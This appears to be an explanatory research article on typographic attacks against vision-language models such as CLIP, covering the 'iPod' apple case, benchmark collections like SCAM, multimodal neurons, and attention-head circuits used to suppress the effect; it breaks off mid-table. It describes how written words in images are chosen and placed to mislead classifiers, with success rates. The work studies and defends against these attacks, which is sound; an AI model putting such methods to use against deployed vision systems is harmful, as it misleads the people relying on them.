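# Do vision-language models rely more on written text in images as they grow?

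## How can a word in a picture mislead an image model, and how is that measured?

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and the image model CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. OpenAI, whose researchers built CLIP and ran the experiment, called this a typographic attack and noted that it requires only pen and paper.

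CLIP is a vision-language model, a neural network that learns from pictures and text together. Such models sort photographs, search image collections and supply the visual input for chatbots that accept pictures. Many can also read embedded text, meaning words visible in the image, such as signs, labels, watermarks or handwriting. This ability helps a model interpret a street sign, but it can mislead the model when someone has put the wrong label on an apple. Whether this harm grows as models get larger depends a good deal on what counts as harm.

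### Training on pictures and captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text. CLIP has two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of 512 to 1,024 numbers depending on the version, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Both networks start without any earlier training on objects or letters.

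Each training step uses a batch of *N* image-caption pairs, and Radford and colleagues set *N* at 32,768. The encoders convert each picture and each caption into a vector, which the program rescales to length 1. It then computes the cosine similarity of every picture with every caption. For vectors of length 1, this is their dot product, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The similarities form an *N* × *N* table, with the true pairs on the diagonal and the *N*² − *N* mismatches elsewhere. Training adjusts both encoders so that the diagonal entries rise and the rest fall.

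Write *u*ᵢ for the vector of picture *i*, *v*ⱼ for the vector of caption *j*, and *s* for a positive number, the logit scale. The loss for matching pictures to captions is then

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s\,u_i\cdot v_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s\,u_i\cdot v_j)}$$

The fraction is a softmax, which converts the scores of all *N* captions for picture *i* into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is small when the true caption has nearly all of the probability. A second term does the same for each caption, using its scores against all *N* pictures, and the total loss is the average of the two terms.

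The logit scale, *s*, multiplies the cosines before the exponential. Papers often give its inverse, called the temperature. Without the scale, the softmax would be almost flat. At *s* = 1, a caption with the highest possible cosine would outweigh one with the lowest by a factor of only about 7, which does little to separate the correct caption from 32,767 others. CLIP learns *s* during training, as it does its other parameters. Radford and colleagues started it at about 14, a temperature of 0.07, and capped it at 100 because training otherwise became unstable. SigLIP, a later family of models, replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no classification of each picture-caption pair. The term "contrastive encoder" covers the image networks of both families.

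This loss doesn't specify which part of a picture should match the caption. If a photograph shows a taxi with the word "taxi" on its roof, and the caption mentions a taxi, both the shape of the car and the written word help the model identify the right caption.

### From a picture to a label

Once trained, the two encoders can label pictures without further training, a procedure known as zero-shot classification. The user lists some candidate labels, puts each one into a phrase such as "A photo of a dog", and runs the phrases through the text encoder. The candidate whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's vector is the answer. If *x* is the picture's vector and *w*₁ to *w*ₖ are the vectors of the *k* candidate phrases, the probability of candidate *c* comes from the same softmax as in training:

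$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s\,x\cdot w_c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp(s\,x\cdot w_j)}$$

Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 kinds of object, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training pictures. Putting "A photo of a" before the label raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the vectors of 80 different phrasings added another 3.5.

The procedure always returns exactly one of the candidates, even when they all fit badly. The vector for a picture of an apple labeled "iPod" may well represent both the apple and the word. The answer "iPod" shows only that this phrase scored higher than the others, not that the vector no longer represents the apple.

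Most encoders in this literature are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches. The model's name gives the patch size. ViT-L/14, for example, is a large vision transformer with patches 14 pixels on a side. An image 224 pixels wide and high yields 256 patches of that size, but only 49 if the patches are 32 pixels on a side. Each patch becomes a vector, and the network adds one more position, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the picture. In the layers that follow, attention heads compute how much weight each position should give to each of the others, then copy over a weighted mixture of their contents. By the last layer, the class token contains information from all the patches, and it becomes the picture's vector.

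A handwritten word covers only some of the image patches, so it can affect the label only to the extent that attention heads carry information about it to the class token. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of typographic attacks on household robots, cites earlier work that traced this transfer to specialised heads in the later layers.

Text in an image can act as a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not where the model is used. A background can do this too. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand in fields, grass predicts "cow" in training, but that cue fails for a cow on a beach. Text can also be excellent evidence, like the word "ketchup" on a ketchup bottle. It becomes a spurious cue when the task is to name the object and the word doesn't match it.

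### A clock, a taxi and a gap of 0.02

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest collection so far of photographs for testing typographic attacks. In its introductory example, a picture shows a clock and the word "taxi". With "clock" and "taxi" as the only candidates, the model gives 12.4% to "clock" and 87.6% to "taxi".

It is worth working out how large a change in the vectors lies behind those percentages. With two candidates, the softmax reduces to a statement about odds:

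$$\frac{p(\text{taxi})}{p(\text{clock})} = \exp(s\,\Delta)$$

where Δ is the picture's cosine similarity with the taxi phrase minus its cosine similarity with the clock phrase. The odds are 87.6 to 12.4, or about 7.06, and the natural logarithm of 7.06 is 1.95. Assume a logit scale of 100, the ceiling in CLIP's training (other encoders may have other values). Then Δ is 1.95 divided by 100, or about 0.02, on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. At CLIP's starting scale of about 14, the same split would require a gap of 0.14.

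A model can therefore give one phrase 88% even when the picture is almost equally similar to both. The logit scale doesn't affect which label comes first, since that depends only on the sign of Δ. Any measure based on accuracy therefore depends on how wide the object's lead was to begin with, as well as on how far the added word moves the picture's vector. A large movement may leave the answer correct if the lead was wide, while a small one is enough to change it if the lead was narrow.

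### Reading ability and typographic drop

Here, reading ability means how well one can recover the written word from a model's internal representation of a picture or from its output. A researcher can test it by training a simple classifier to name the word from that representation or, if the model answers in text, by asking it what the writing says. Typographic drop is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy on the same images with a misleading word added, in percentage points. For example, Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, printed wrong labels on the images in ten standard datasets. The average accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 fell from 61.6% to 34.6%, a typographic drop of 27 points.

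A model needs some reading ability before a word can pull it towards a particular wrong answer, so a small drop in accuracy can be a sign of poor reading rather than robustness. One ViT-B/32 in the survey by Westerhoff and colleagues had processed only about 13 million image-caption pairs in training, which is very few by current standards. It scored 74.7% on clean photographs, a fairly poor result for object recognition, and 74.3% on attacked ones. That 0.4-point drop would rank it among the most robust encoders in the survey, but it had probably barely learned to read.

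The reverse is also possible: a model can read well and show little or no drop. A picture's vector has hundreds of dimensions, and information about the written word can lie along directions that the phrases for objects hardly use. A classifier trained to detect the word would find it there, but the cosine similarity with "a photo of a taxi" would barely change. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022) looked for this kind of separation in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* and used what they found to defend against typographic attacks.

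Large vision-language models are language models that receive images through a vision encoder and answer in text. They have another way to avoid being misled, because they can transcribe the note correctly and still answer "clock" when the question is about the object. The evidence on how reading scores relate to drops in these models is mixed. Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger language models in the LLaVA family had both better reading scores and smaller drops, but they also cite Kimura and colleagues (2024), who found the opposite correlation.

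### The test sets

Researchers can make typographic attacks digitally or photograph them. For their digital attacks, Azuma and Matsui followed an earlier recipe. They cropped each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, picked a wrong class name from the dataset's list, and printed it at a random position in one of three fonts and one of eight colours, at 20 to 40 points. Photographed attacks take more work than digital ones, and there are four main collections of them.

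| Test set | Images | Objects | Attack words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAM | 1,162 | 660 | 206 |
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Materzyńska set | 180 | 20 | 8 |
| PAINT | 110 | 89 | 87 |

Westerhoff and colleagues give these counts, but other papers differ on some of them. Azuma and Matsui, who created RTA-100, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) both count 171 images and 19 categories in the Materzyńska set, so the version in circulation is probably a little smaller than the original. The 2026 paper also describes RTA-100 as a mixture of synthetic and real images from ten ordinary datasets and two attack datasets. That seems to describe everything Azuma and Matsui tested on, since they present RTA-100 itself as a real-world set.

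For SCAM, nine contributors placed one sticky note next to each object they found in homes, shops and streets, then photographed the scenes with nine different smartphones. Each note had a handwritten English word or short phrase unrelated to the object. The words range from everyday vocabulary to terms relevant to self-driving cars, such as "pedestrian" or "no left turn".

Unlike the older collections, SCAM has two edited versions of every photograph. For NoSCAM, Westerhoff and colleagues painted over the writing in the colour of the note. The note still covers the same part of the scene, so a difference in accuracy between the original and NoSCAM reflects the writing rather than the paper. For SynthSCAM, they digitally added the original word back onto the blank note in a standard typeface, matching the colour of the ink.

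### What the scores mean

Westerhoff and colleagues test contrastive encoders on SCAM by comparing the picture's vector with two text vectors, one for the object's name and one for the attack word, each averaged over 32 phrasings. The encoder's answer is whichever word has the vector more similar to the picture's, so guessing would score 50%. Most well-trained encoders score above 97% on NoSCAM, since it is easy to choose between "clock" and "taxi" when the note beside the clock is blank. On SCAM, the version of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 that takes 336-pixel images scores 34%, choosing the written word over the object in about two photographs out of three.

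That 34% is close to the 34.6% that Azuma and Matsui report for ViT-B/32 on their ten datasets, but the two figures are not comparable. Those datasets have between 10 and 1,000 classes, so guessing would score 10% at best, and a wrong answer is not necessarily the written word. For photographed attacks, Azuma and Matsui again use a longer list of candidates, containing all the object names and all the words on the labels. This makes less difference than one might expect. They report 47.2% for ViT-B/32 on RTA-100 and 50.0% on PAINT, while Westerhoff and colleagues report 51.4% and 52.7% for the same encoder. Some of that gap may come from differences in phrasing.

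The two-way design makes the test less realistic because the attack word is always among the candidates. A shop's image classifier with no "taxi" category could not label the clock "taxi", whatever was written on the note. SCAM measures whether a model chooses the object or the word when both are options, which is the right comparison between models but a poor estimate of how often a deployed system would fail.

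For models that answer in text, Westerhoff and colleagues pose the same choice as a question about what the image depicts, with the object and the attack word as options (a) and (b). They randomise the order in case a model favours one position. Fewer than 1% of the answers fall outside the expected format. They acknowledge that using a single simple prompt and only English words is a limitation.

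### Handwriting, print and the size of the note

Much of the research on typographic attacks relies on digital text, so it matters whether handwritten words have the same effect. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that they do, which is broadly right, although the size of the effect differs. Across 99 contrastive encoders, the average typographic drop was 26 points with handwriting and 36 points with digital text. The difference may arise because a clean typeface is easier to read than handwriting.

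Westerhoff and colleagues also compare the results for each photograph, using encoders with more than 90% accuracy on the clean images. On average, the handwritten and digital versions had the same outcome in 989 of 1,161 cases (85%). Both attacks failed in 648 cases and both succeeded in 341. Only the digital word misled the encoder in 154 cases, and only the handwriting did in 18. Testing a contrastive encoder with digital text will therefore catch nearly all of the photographs on which handwriting would succeed, but it will overstate how many there are.

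Agreement was somewhat lower, at 81%, for the models that answer in text. Only the digital word succeeded in 96 cases, and only the handwriting in 124. The overall success rates were close, but digital text failed on more than a third of the photographs where handwriting worked. Digital text is therefore a reasonable substitute for handwriting when estimating an average, but it is less reliable for predicting the result for a given picture.

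Westerhoff and colleagues also recorded what percentage of each image the note covers, and found that accuracy falls as this percentage rises. This may be partly because the encoder receives little detail from a small note. A square note that covers 5% of a 224-pixel image is about 50 pixels wide, which is between three and four patches for a ViT-L/14 and less than two for a ViT-B/32. However, nobody varied the size of the note while keeping the rest of the scene fixed, and photographs with large notes may also differ in how close the camera was or how much of the frame the object fills. For the same reason, average scores from two collections with different note sizes are hard to compare, even when the encoder and the scoring are identical.

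## How was it discovered that CLIP reads, and what are multimodal neurons?

The apple labelled "iPod" came out of a broader project to find out what individual units inside CLIP respond to. Many of these units respond to both a thing and its written name. Neuroscientists had already seen this in a few cells of the human brain.

### The "Halle Berry" cell

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded single neurons in eight people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began. The patients looked at pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. One cell in the hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and the letters "Halle Berry". It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to pictures of anyone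 else as Catwoman.

Such cells were rare. Of the 993 units in the recordings (a unit is one cell, or a few whose signals couldn't be separated), 132 responded to at least one picture. Only eight responded to a particular person and to that person's written name but to no other name. The true number is probably a little higher, since three of the 21 sessions included no names. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes later recordings in which a cell responded to Oprah Winfrey's spoken name as well as to her picture and her written name.

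These cells probably aren't responsible for recognising people. They lie in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that patients who have lost parts of it on both sides can generally still perceive images. A cell can therefore respond to both a face and a name without being necessary for seeing either. It is similarly uncertain whether CLIP needs its multimodal neurons to recognise the things they respond to.

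### Spider-Man and the finance neuron

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, according to the credits in the article by Goh and colleagues. Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov then came across a unit that responds to photographs of spiders, to the written word "spider", and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. The article calls such units multimodal neurons. The words they respond to are always embedded in images, not typed as captions.

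Most of the study concerns RN50x4, a mid-sized version of CLIP. Its image encoder is a convolutional network rather than a vision transformer, so it slides small filters across the picture in successive layers. A neuron here is one of those filters, and its activation measures how strongly it responds. The last convolutional layer has 2,560 neurons. Neuron 1330, which OpenAI calls the finance neuron, responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Another responds to waste containers and to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage", but also to necklaces, which is harder to explain.

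The comparison with brain cells is loose because CLIP's neurons also respond, more weakly, to related things. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, responds somewhat to Mike Pence. Goh and colleagues therefore think of these neurons as something like topics rather than detectors for one person or thing.

### How to find out what a neuron responds to

One of the three main methods Goh and colleagues used was feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image's pixels step by step to raise a neuron's activation as far as it can. The resulting synthetic picture shows what the neuron responds to most. This works poorly for a neuron that responds to both faces and words, because the program tends to draw a jumble of the two or only one of them. The researchers therefore steered the process towards a theme, such as faces, logos or text, to get a separate picture for each theme from the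 same neuron.

The second method is to run many real images through the network and look at those that activate the neuron most. This is simple, but it shows only the extremes. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", and the images that activate it strongly contain mostly flags, country names and other national symbols. The researchers also labelled more than 400 images from across the neuron's range, without seeing the activations. They found that medium activations, which are far more common, mostly reflected the ethnicity of the people in the picture.

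For the third method, the researchers rendered dictionary words as images of text and recorded which words activated each neuron. This is the most direct evidence that CLIP reads, because the images contain only letters.

The researchers classified a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer to see how often a neuron makes sense to a human. They judged 76% to be interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated but recognisable things, and 6% remained obscure. With only 50 neurons, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% is 64% to 88%. An interpretable neuron isn't necessarily multimodal, so the sample doesn't show what share of neurons respond to both words and objects.

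### Spelling, meaning and alphabets

Some neurons respond to spelling rather than meaning. The activation of one that detects "-ing", for example, depends roughly on how many letters would have to be added, removed or replaced to turn a string into that ending. Goh and colleagues suspect that such neurons help the network represent words it can't fully read.

A comparison of whole words shows the same mixture. The researchers took the activations for a picture of a word and subtracted the average over pictures of 10,000 English words, which removes whatever all pictures of black letters on white have in common. They then found the words with the most similar results. For "France", these included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs". For the same word, an older set of word vectors learned from text alone gives "Austria", "Belgium" and "Germany". CLIP's encoder had learned something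 about what "France" means, but the word's appearance still mattered a good deal.

CLIP's developers filtered its training data to keep English text, but CLIP can still read some words in other languages. One neuron for positive feelings responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke", "Gracias" and the Indonesian "Selamat". The researchers found no case of the model connecting a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. Arabic, Chinese or Japanese writing activates the neuron for the corresponding part of the world, so the encoder recognises the script without reading the word. The researchers suggest two explanations for this difference, neither of which they tested. More text in Latin-alphabet languages may have passed through the filter, or a new language may be easier to learn from a few examples once the alphabet is familiar.

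### The attack experiment

Once it was clear that CLIP was using text to classify images, Radford proposed studying typographic attacks. The handwritten labels had shown that such attacks could work but not how often, so the team automated them. A program pasted the attack text at the same eight places on each of 1,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, in the same style of lettering. The team counted an attack as successful if the model's first choice became the target class, and excluded images that the model already put in that class.

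In one example, the model's top label for a photograph of a chihuahua is "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5%. With the word "pizza" pasted over the photograph eight times, the model assigns 83.7% to "pizza" and 1.5% to "Chihuahua".

| Target class | Attack text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
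| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks reached a 97% success rate while changing about 7% of the pixels. Before any attack, the model classified 74.2% of the images correctly. The success rates don't measure how much the added text lowers accuracy, because an attack that changes a correct answer to some third class lowers accuracy but counts as a failure.

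The attack texts were also not chosen at random. The researchers found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for neurons that were sensitive to particular text, and found others, including "shark", "pizza" and "iPod", by searching all the short ImageNet class names for ones that worked. The rates therefore show how bad an attack can be when the attacker chooses the word, not what an average word would do. The attacks also repeated the word eight times in each picture, which few real signs do.

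The rates in the table come from a linear probe rather than from zero-shot classification. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled photographs, using the encoder's activations as its input. If *a*ₖ is the activation of neuron *k*, the score for class *c* is

$$\text{score}_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\,a_k$$

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Photographs of piggy banks activate the finance neuron, so the probe can learn a positive weight from that neuron to "piggy bank". If "$$$" on a picture of a dog activates the same neuron, the score for "piggy bank" rises. No text encoder takes part, and the probe never receives the class names as words.

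### What the 2021 study found about size

Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in CLIP models of several sizes, including every one they examined. The neurons seemed similar in an earlier version that learned to generate captions instead of matching them to pictures. They couldn't get feature visualisation to work well on the largest CLIP model, and didn't understand why. All the attack rates come from one model, RN50x4.

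The study found neurons of this kind in networks of more than one size, but it didn't count them by size, and it reported attack rates for only one size. It therefore doesn't show how either changes with scale.

### "Read first, look later"

Noever and Miller Noever soon tested many more kinds of conflict between words and pictures in *Reading Isn't Believing* (2021), and concluded that CLIP tended to "read first, look later". They compared it with ResNeXt, a classifier trained without captions. CLIP classified an apple labelled "bee" as a bee with more than 98% confidence. When they wrote "beetle", which wasn't among the candidate labels, CLIP again chose "bee".

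In several of their other examples, CLIP's answer matched the picture rather than the text. A small "bike" on a photograph of a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence without changing its answer, but a larger "mountain bike" did change it. "Meat loaf" changed the answer when written on an empty crossword puzzle, but it had to be much bigger on a puzzle already full of words. When the word "alphabet" was written in spider webs, CLIP answered "spider web". In one case, changing "Granny" to "Grannie" was enough to make CLIP's answer match the picture, though misspelled labels still misled the model about a golf ball.

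Noever and Miller Noever designed these individual examples to probe the model, and they report no success rates. The examples suggest that a word has to be large and legible to override what the rest of the picture shows. The phrase "read first, look later" is a misleading description of the mechanism, since CLIP processes the whole picture in a single pass and has no separate stages for reading and looking.

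### How far the Stroop comparison holds

Goh and colleagues compare the attacks to the Stroop effect, a finding about human attention. Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, asked people to name the ink colour of words that spelled a different colour, such as "red" printed in blue. Simply Psychology's *Stroop Effect Experiment in Psychology* reports that this took them 47 seconds (74.3%) longer than naming the colours of plain squares. A conflicting word disturbs colour naming more than a conflicting colour disturbs reading.

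CLIP is also much better at identifying a written colour word than the colour of its ink. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, tested it on 90 images of colour words in conflicting ink. CLIP chose the right word for 97.8% of the images when the candidate phrases described the word, but the right ink for only 20% when they described the colour. SigLIP-2, a newer encoder, chose the right ink for 5 to 6%, below the 10% expected from guessing among the ten colours. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, found much the same with a far larger set of images. On a white background, CLIP named the ink colour 16.7% of the time and the written colour 81.1%.

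When Teker and colleagues replaced the colour words with made-up ones such as "GRIV", CLIP named the ink colour correctly about 78% of the time. With real colour words, the share of answers that matched the ink colour rose from 12% to 32% as they lowered the contrast between the word and the background. The interference therefore depends on the word being legible and having a relevant meaning, as it does in people.

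The comparison fails in three ways, and Goh and colleagues point out the first. People can slow down when the task gets harder, but CLIP does the same amount of computation for every picture, so the conflict causes errors instead of delays. People make errors too, but fewer. In *The Role of Intelligence Quotient and Emotional Intelligence in Cognitive Control Processes*, conflicting colour words raised the average response time from 417 to 472 milliseconds and the error rate from 2.9% to 17.5%. Naming a pictured object with a distracting word present is closer to the apple and the iPod, and *The roles of shared vs. distinctive conceptual features in lexical access* reports errors on only 1.6% of trials for that task.

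People can also follow an instruction to ignore the word, whereas a contrastive encoder receives no instruction. The user can change only the candidate phrases, which don't affect the picture's vector. Arias and colleagues tried five phrasings on words with coloured backgrounds, and CLIP named the ink colour no more than 2.4% of the time with any of them.

The third difference concerns meaning. People take longer to name a picture when the distracting word belongs to the same category, such as "cat" on a picture of a dog, than when it is unrelated. *Neural Correlates of Semantic Interference and Phonological Facilitation in Picture Naming* (Arrigoni, Rappo and colleagues, 2024) reviews this research. A common explanation is that the word and the picture activate related concepts, which then compete. If CLIP's errors came from concepts that words and pictures share, we might expect a similar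 pattern.

### Do the neurons explain the errors?

Multimodal neurons could explain typographic attacks if the written word activates a neuron that raises an object's score enough to change the label. OpenAI explains the dog labeled as a piggy bank this way, saying the attack forced the finance neuron to fire. But the researchers forced it by writing on the picture, which may well have changed hundreds of other neurons too. They don't report holding the finance neuron at its normal level to see whether CLIP would still label the dog a piggy bank.

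In a different experiment, the researchers intervened directly by giving the network a blank image and raising the activation of a neuron linked to an emotion. The score for the matching emotion word went up. A single neuron can therefore affect how well an image matches a phrase, but the experiment doesn't show how much of a typographic attack's effect works through such neurons.

A written word could also mislead zero-shot classification without any neuron responding to both the word and the object it names. A caption that mentions a dog may accompany a photograph of a dog or a picture of the word "dog". The vector for "a photo of a dog" could therefore match both images, even if the image encoder represents the animal and the word along entirely separate directions.

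Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*, found some support for this second account. They pasted 150 words, such as "animal" and "dog", onto each of 274 pictures, making 41,100 images. The added word changed the label chosen by CLIP's ViT-B/32 in 74% of cases when the words and labels were specific, and in 93% when both were broad categories. Related words were no more likely to change the label than unrelated ones, although the human pattern would suggest they should be. Similarity in spelling made no difference either. The researchers also compared the pictures' vectors with one another before and after adding a word. Adding "animal" made the vectors of all the pictures more alike, but had no special effect on those of animals. Five other CLIP encoders, including RN50x4, gave similar results. The researchers conclude that CLIP represents written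 words separately from the things they name.

That conclusion is probably too strong. When a word already changes 93% of labels, related words can do little better. Comparing vectors is also a weak test, because a word that pushed every picture towards "animal" by the same amount would leave most of the differences between the pictures unchanged.

The linear probe results are harder to explain if CLIP keeps its representations of written words completely separate from those of the things they bring to mind. The probe learned its classes from photographs, without any phrases, so "meow" can produce "Siamese cat" only if the word changes activations that the probe learned to associate with photographs of Siamese cats. Some of the attacks might work because the photographs contained text, since real waste containers may well have "trash" written on them, but few photographs of Siamese cats can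 include the word "meow". At least some written words must therefore share part of their representation with the things they bring to mind. It is unclear how many do, because Goh and colleagues selected words that worked.

Arias and colleagues sorted CLIP's neurons by their responses to coloured words. They found many that respond only to text, especially in the deepest layers, and fewer that respond to both a colour and its written name. Teker and colleagues edited CLIP's vector for a picture by subtracting the pattern for one colour and adding the pattern for another. Swapping the patterns for written words moved CLIP's preference to the new word every time, while swapping the patterns for ink colour worked in only 37% of cases. They caution that their method may have missed part of how CLIP represents ink colour. Still, a strong representation of the word seems to be enough to decide CLIP's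 answer, whether or not the same neurons also respond to what the word names.

The multimodal neurons are therefore good evidence that CLIP reads, and they helped the researchers choose words that work as attacks. They may cause part of the attacks' effect, but nobody has shown that they cause most of it. Settling this requires switching off parts of the network during an attack, which *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) did with attention heads rather than single neurons.

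## Where in the network does the written word take over?

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, traced how a written word gets into the vector that CLIP uses to label a picture. They found that a small set of attention heads in the second half of the network carries most of the word's influence. *Dyslexify*, previously titled *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, covers five encoders of increasing size, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG, all from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP-style models.

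### When the word reaches the class token

Each layer of a vision transformer has attention heads and a small network called an MLP, which processes each position separately. Both add their output to the vector at each position, but only the heads can move information about a written word from the patches to the class token.

To find out where this happens, Hufe and colleagues took ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and printed a wrong class name at a random place on each picture. Each picture in the resulting set, ImageNet-100-Typo, has two labels, one for the object and one for the word. They then trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer, one to predict each label.

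Accuracy for the object rose gradually from layer to layer. Accuracy for the word stayed low through the early layers, climbed steeply in the second half, and passed 99% at the last layer in all five encoders.

The probe's 99% accuracy shows that the final class token nearly always contains enough information to identify the word, even in the smallest of the five encoders. It doesn't show that the encoder could read an arbitrary word, because the probe only has to tell 100 known words apart, in three common typefaces. Accuracy this high also leaves almost no room for larger encoders to do better than smaller ones.

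Within a layer, probe accuracy tended to rise after the attention heads and fall after the MLP. Hufe and colleagues checked this in ViT-B by counting how many independent directions they needed to account for 95% of the variation in the class token. The count also mostly rose after attention and fell after the MLP, especially in layers 3 to 7, though some of the last layers showed the reverse.

### Heads that attend to text

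The next step was to rank the heads by how much of their attention goes to text. Hufe and colleagues took 10,000 photographs from the website Unsplash that contained little writing, and added text at the bottom centre of each, within the lowest two rows of patches. For head *i* in layer *ℓ*, let *A*ₜ(*x*) be the weight that the class token gives to patch *t* of picture *x*. Let 1(*t*) be 1 if the patch belongs to the text region and 0 otherwise. With *P* patches and a set of pictures *D*, the typographic attention score is

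$$T_{i,\ell} = \sum_{x \in D} \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{P} \mathbb{1}(t)\,A_t(x)}{\sum_{t=1}^{P} A_t(x)}$$

For each picture, the fraction is the share of the head's attention to patches that falls on the text, excluding the weight the class token gives to itself. The average share is the mean of these fractions over all pictures. If both rows of patches count as text, a head that spread its attention evenly over the 14 × 14 patches of a ViT-B/16 would have an average share of about 14%.

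In ViT-B, most heads showed no preference for the text. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network. The word probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after the layers that contain these heads.

The highest-scoring head in ViT-B is head 5 in layer 6. It gives more weight to the patches when a picture contains text, and more to the class token when it doesn't, in which case it copies little from the picture. On the unmodified ImageNet-100 pictures, the total weight on patches formed two clusters, and the pictures in the higher cluster contained incidental text such as watermarks and copyright tags. In a random pair of one attacked and one unmodified picture, the attacked one has the higher weight about 89% of the time. Some of the exceptions are presumably unmodified pictures with watermarks, so the head may detect text better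 than this figure suggests.

The text is always at the bottom, so the score would also be high for a head that favours the bottom edge of any picture. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* found signs of this problem using a related score. In ViT-B/16, that score still predicted fairly well which heads mattered for attacks when a blank border replaced the text. In the larger ViT-H/14, borders and patterns without text predicted very little.

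### Building the circuit

Hufe and colleagues therefore also switched heads off and measured the effect on the labels. To switch off a head, they set its contribution to the class token to zero and left its contributions to the patches unchanged.

The procedure starts with the highest-scoring head and works down the ranking. At each step, it switches off one more head and measures accuracy on the training images of ImageNet-100 and ImageNet-100-Typo. If accuracy on the attacked images doesn't improve, the procedure turns that head back on and moves to the next one, and it stops after ten failures in a row. If accuracy improves, the head joins the circuit, unless clean accuracy is now at least 1 point below the original model's, in which case the search ends. The procedure doesn't retrain the remaining weights afterward.

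The final circuits contain 8 heads in ViT-B, 29 in ViT-L, 24 in ViT-H, 29 in ViT-g and 26 in ViT-bigG. Hufe and colleagues report the largest share in ViT-L, at 10.1% of all heads. Their totals imply 12 heads per layer in every model, but *Label-Free Localization* counts 16, which would lower ViT-L's share to about 7.6%. Either way, about 90% or more of the heads in each model keep working normally.

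These circuits may be incomplete. The search adds heads one at a time, so it can skip a head whose removal helps only when another head is also removed. It also stops when clean accuracy has fallen too far, even if written text still influences the model's predictions.

### Shifting attention between the patches and the class token

Hufe and colleagues also varied the heads' attention by degrees instead of switching them off. They set the weight that the class token gives to itself to a chosen value α, then rescaled the weights on the patches to fill the rest:

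$$A^{\alpha} = \left[\,\alpha,\ \ (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A^{*}}{\lVert A^{*}\rVert}\,\right]$$

Here *A*\* is the list of weights on the patches and ‖*A*\*‖ is their sum. Suppose a head gives 60% of its weight to the class token, 10% to one patch and 30% to another. Setting α to 0.4 leaves 60% for the patches, so their weights become 15% and 45%. At α = 1, the head copies nothing from the patches.

Hufe and colleagues report in their main text that raising α in the circuit's heads made attacks less effective and lowering it made them more effective. A figure caption reverses this, but the main text must be right, because α is the class token's share in the equation and raising it leaves less for the patches. In their example, a picture of a firearm carries the word "banana". The model gives "banana" 96.8% at one end of the α range and "firearm" 75.4% at the other.

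This is good evidence that the heads cause the errors rather than just respond to text. The test changes the weight on every patch, so it doesn't strictly show that the heads carry only information about text. But switching them off barely affects clean accuracy, so they can't carry much else that is necessary for naming objects.

*Label-Free Localization* compares its selected heads with random ones, switching off 20 random sets of late-layer heads in each of five OpenCLIP encoders. The average change in accuracy on attacked images ranged from −5.1 to +7.9 points across encoders, while clean accuracy fell by 3.9 to 11.6 points. Switching off the heads selected without class labels raised accuracy on attacked images by 12.8 to 23.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.3. In ViT-bigG/14, however, the best random set came within 0.2 points of the selected one.

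### What the gains show about size

The table gives accuracy in percent and gains in percentage points. Undefended accuracy is the accuracy with the circuit off minus the gain Hufe and colleagues report. The last two columns compare each encoder's accuracy on ImageNet-100 and ImageNet-100-Typo before and after switching off the circuit.

| Encoder | RTA-100, undefended | Gain | ImageNet-100-Typo, undefended | Gain | Typographic drop before | Drop after |
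|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 56.3 | 12.0 | 46.9 | 19.9 | 27.4 | 8.2 |
| ViT-L | 54.4 | 16.6 | 51.9 | 20.3 | 27.9 | 7.3 |
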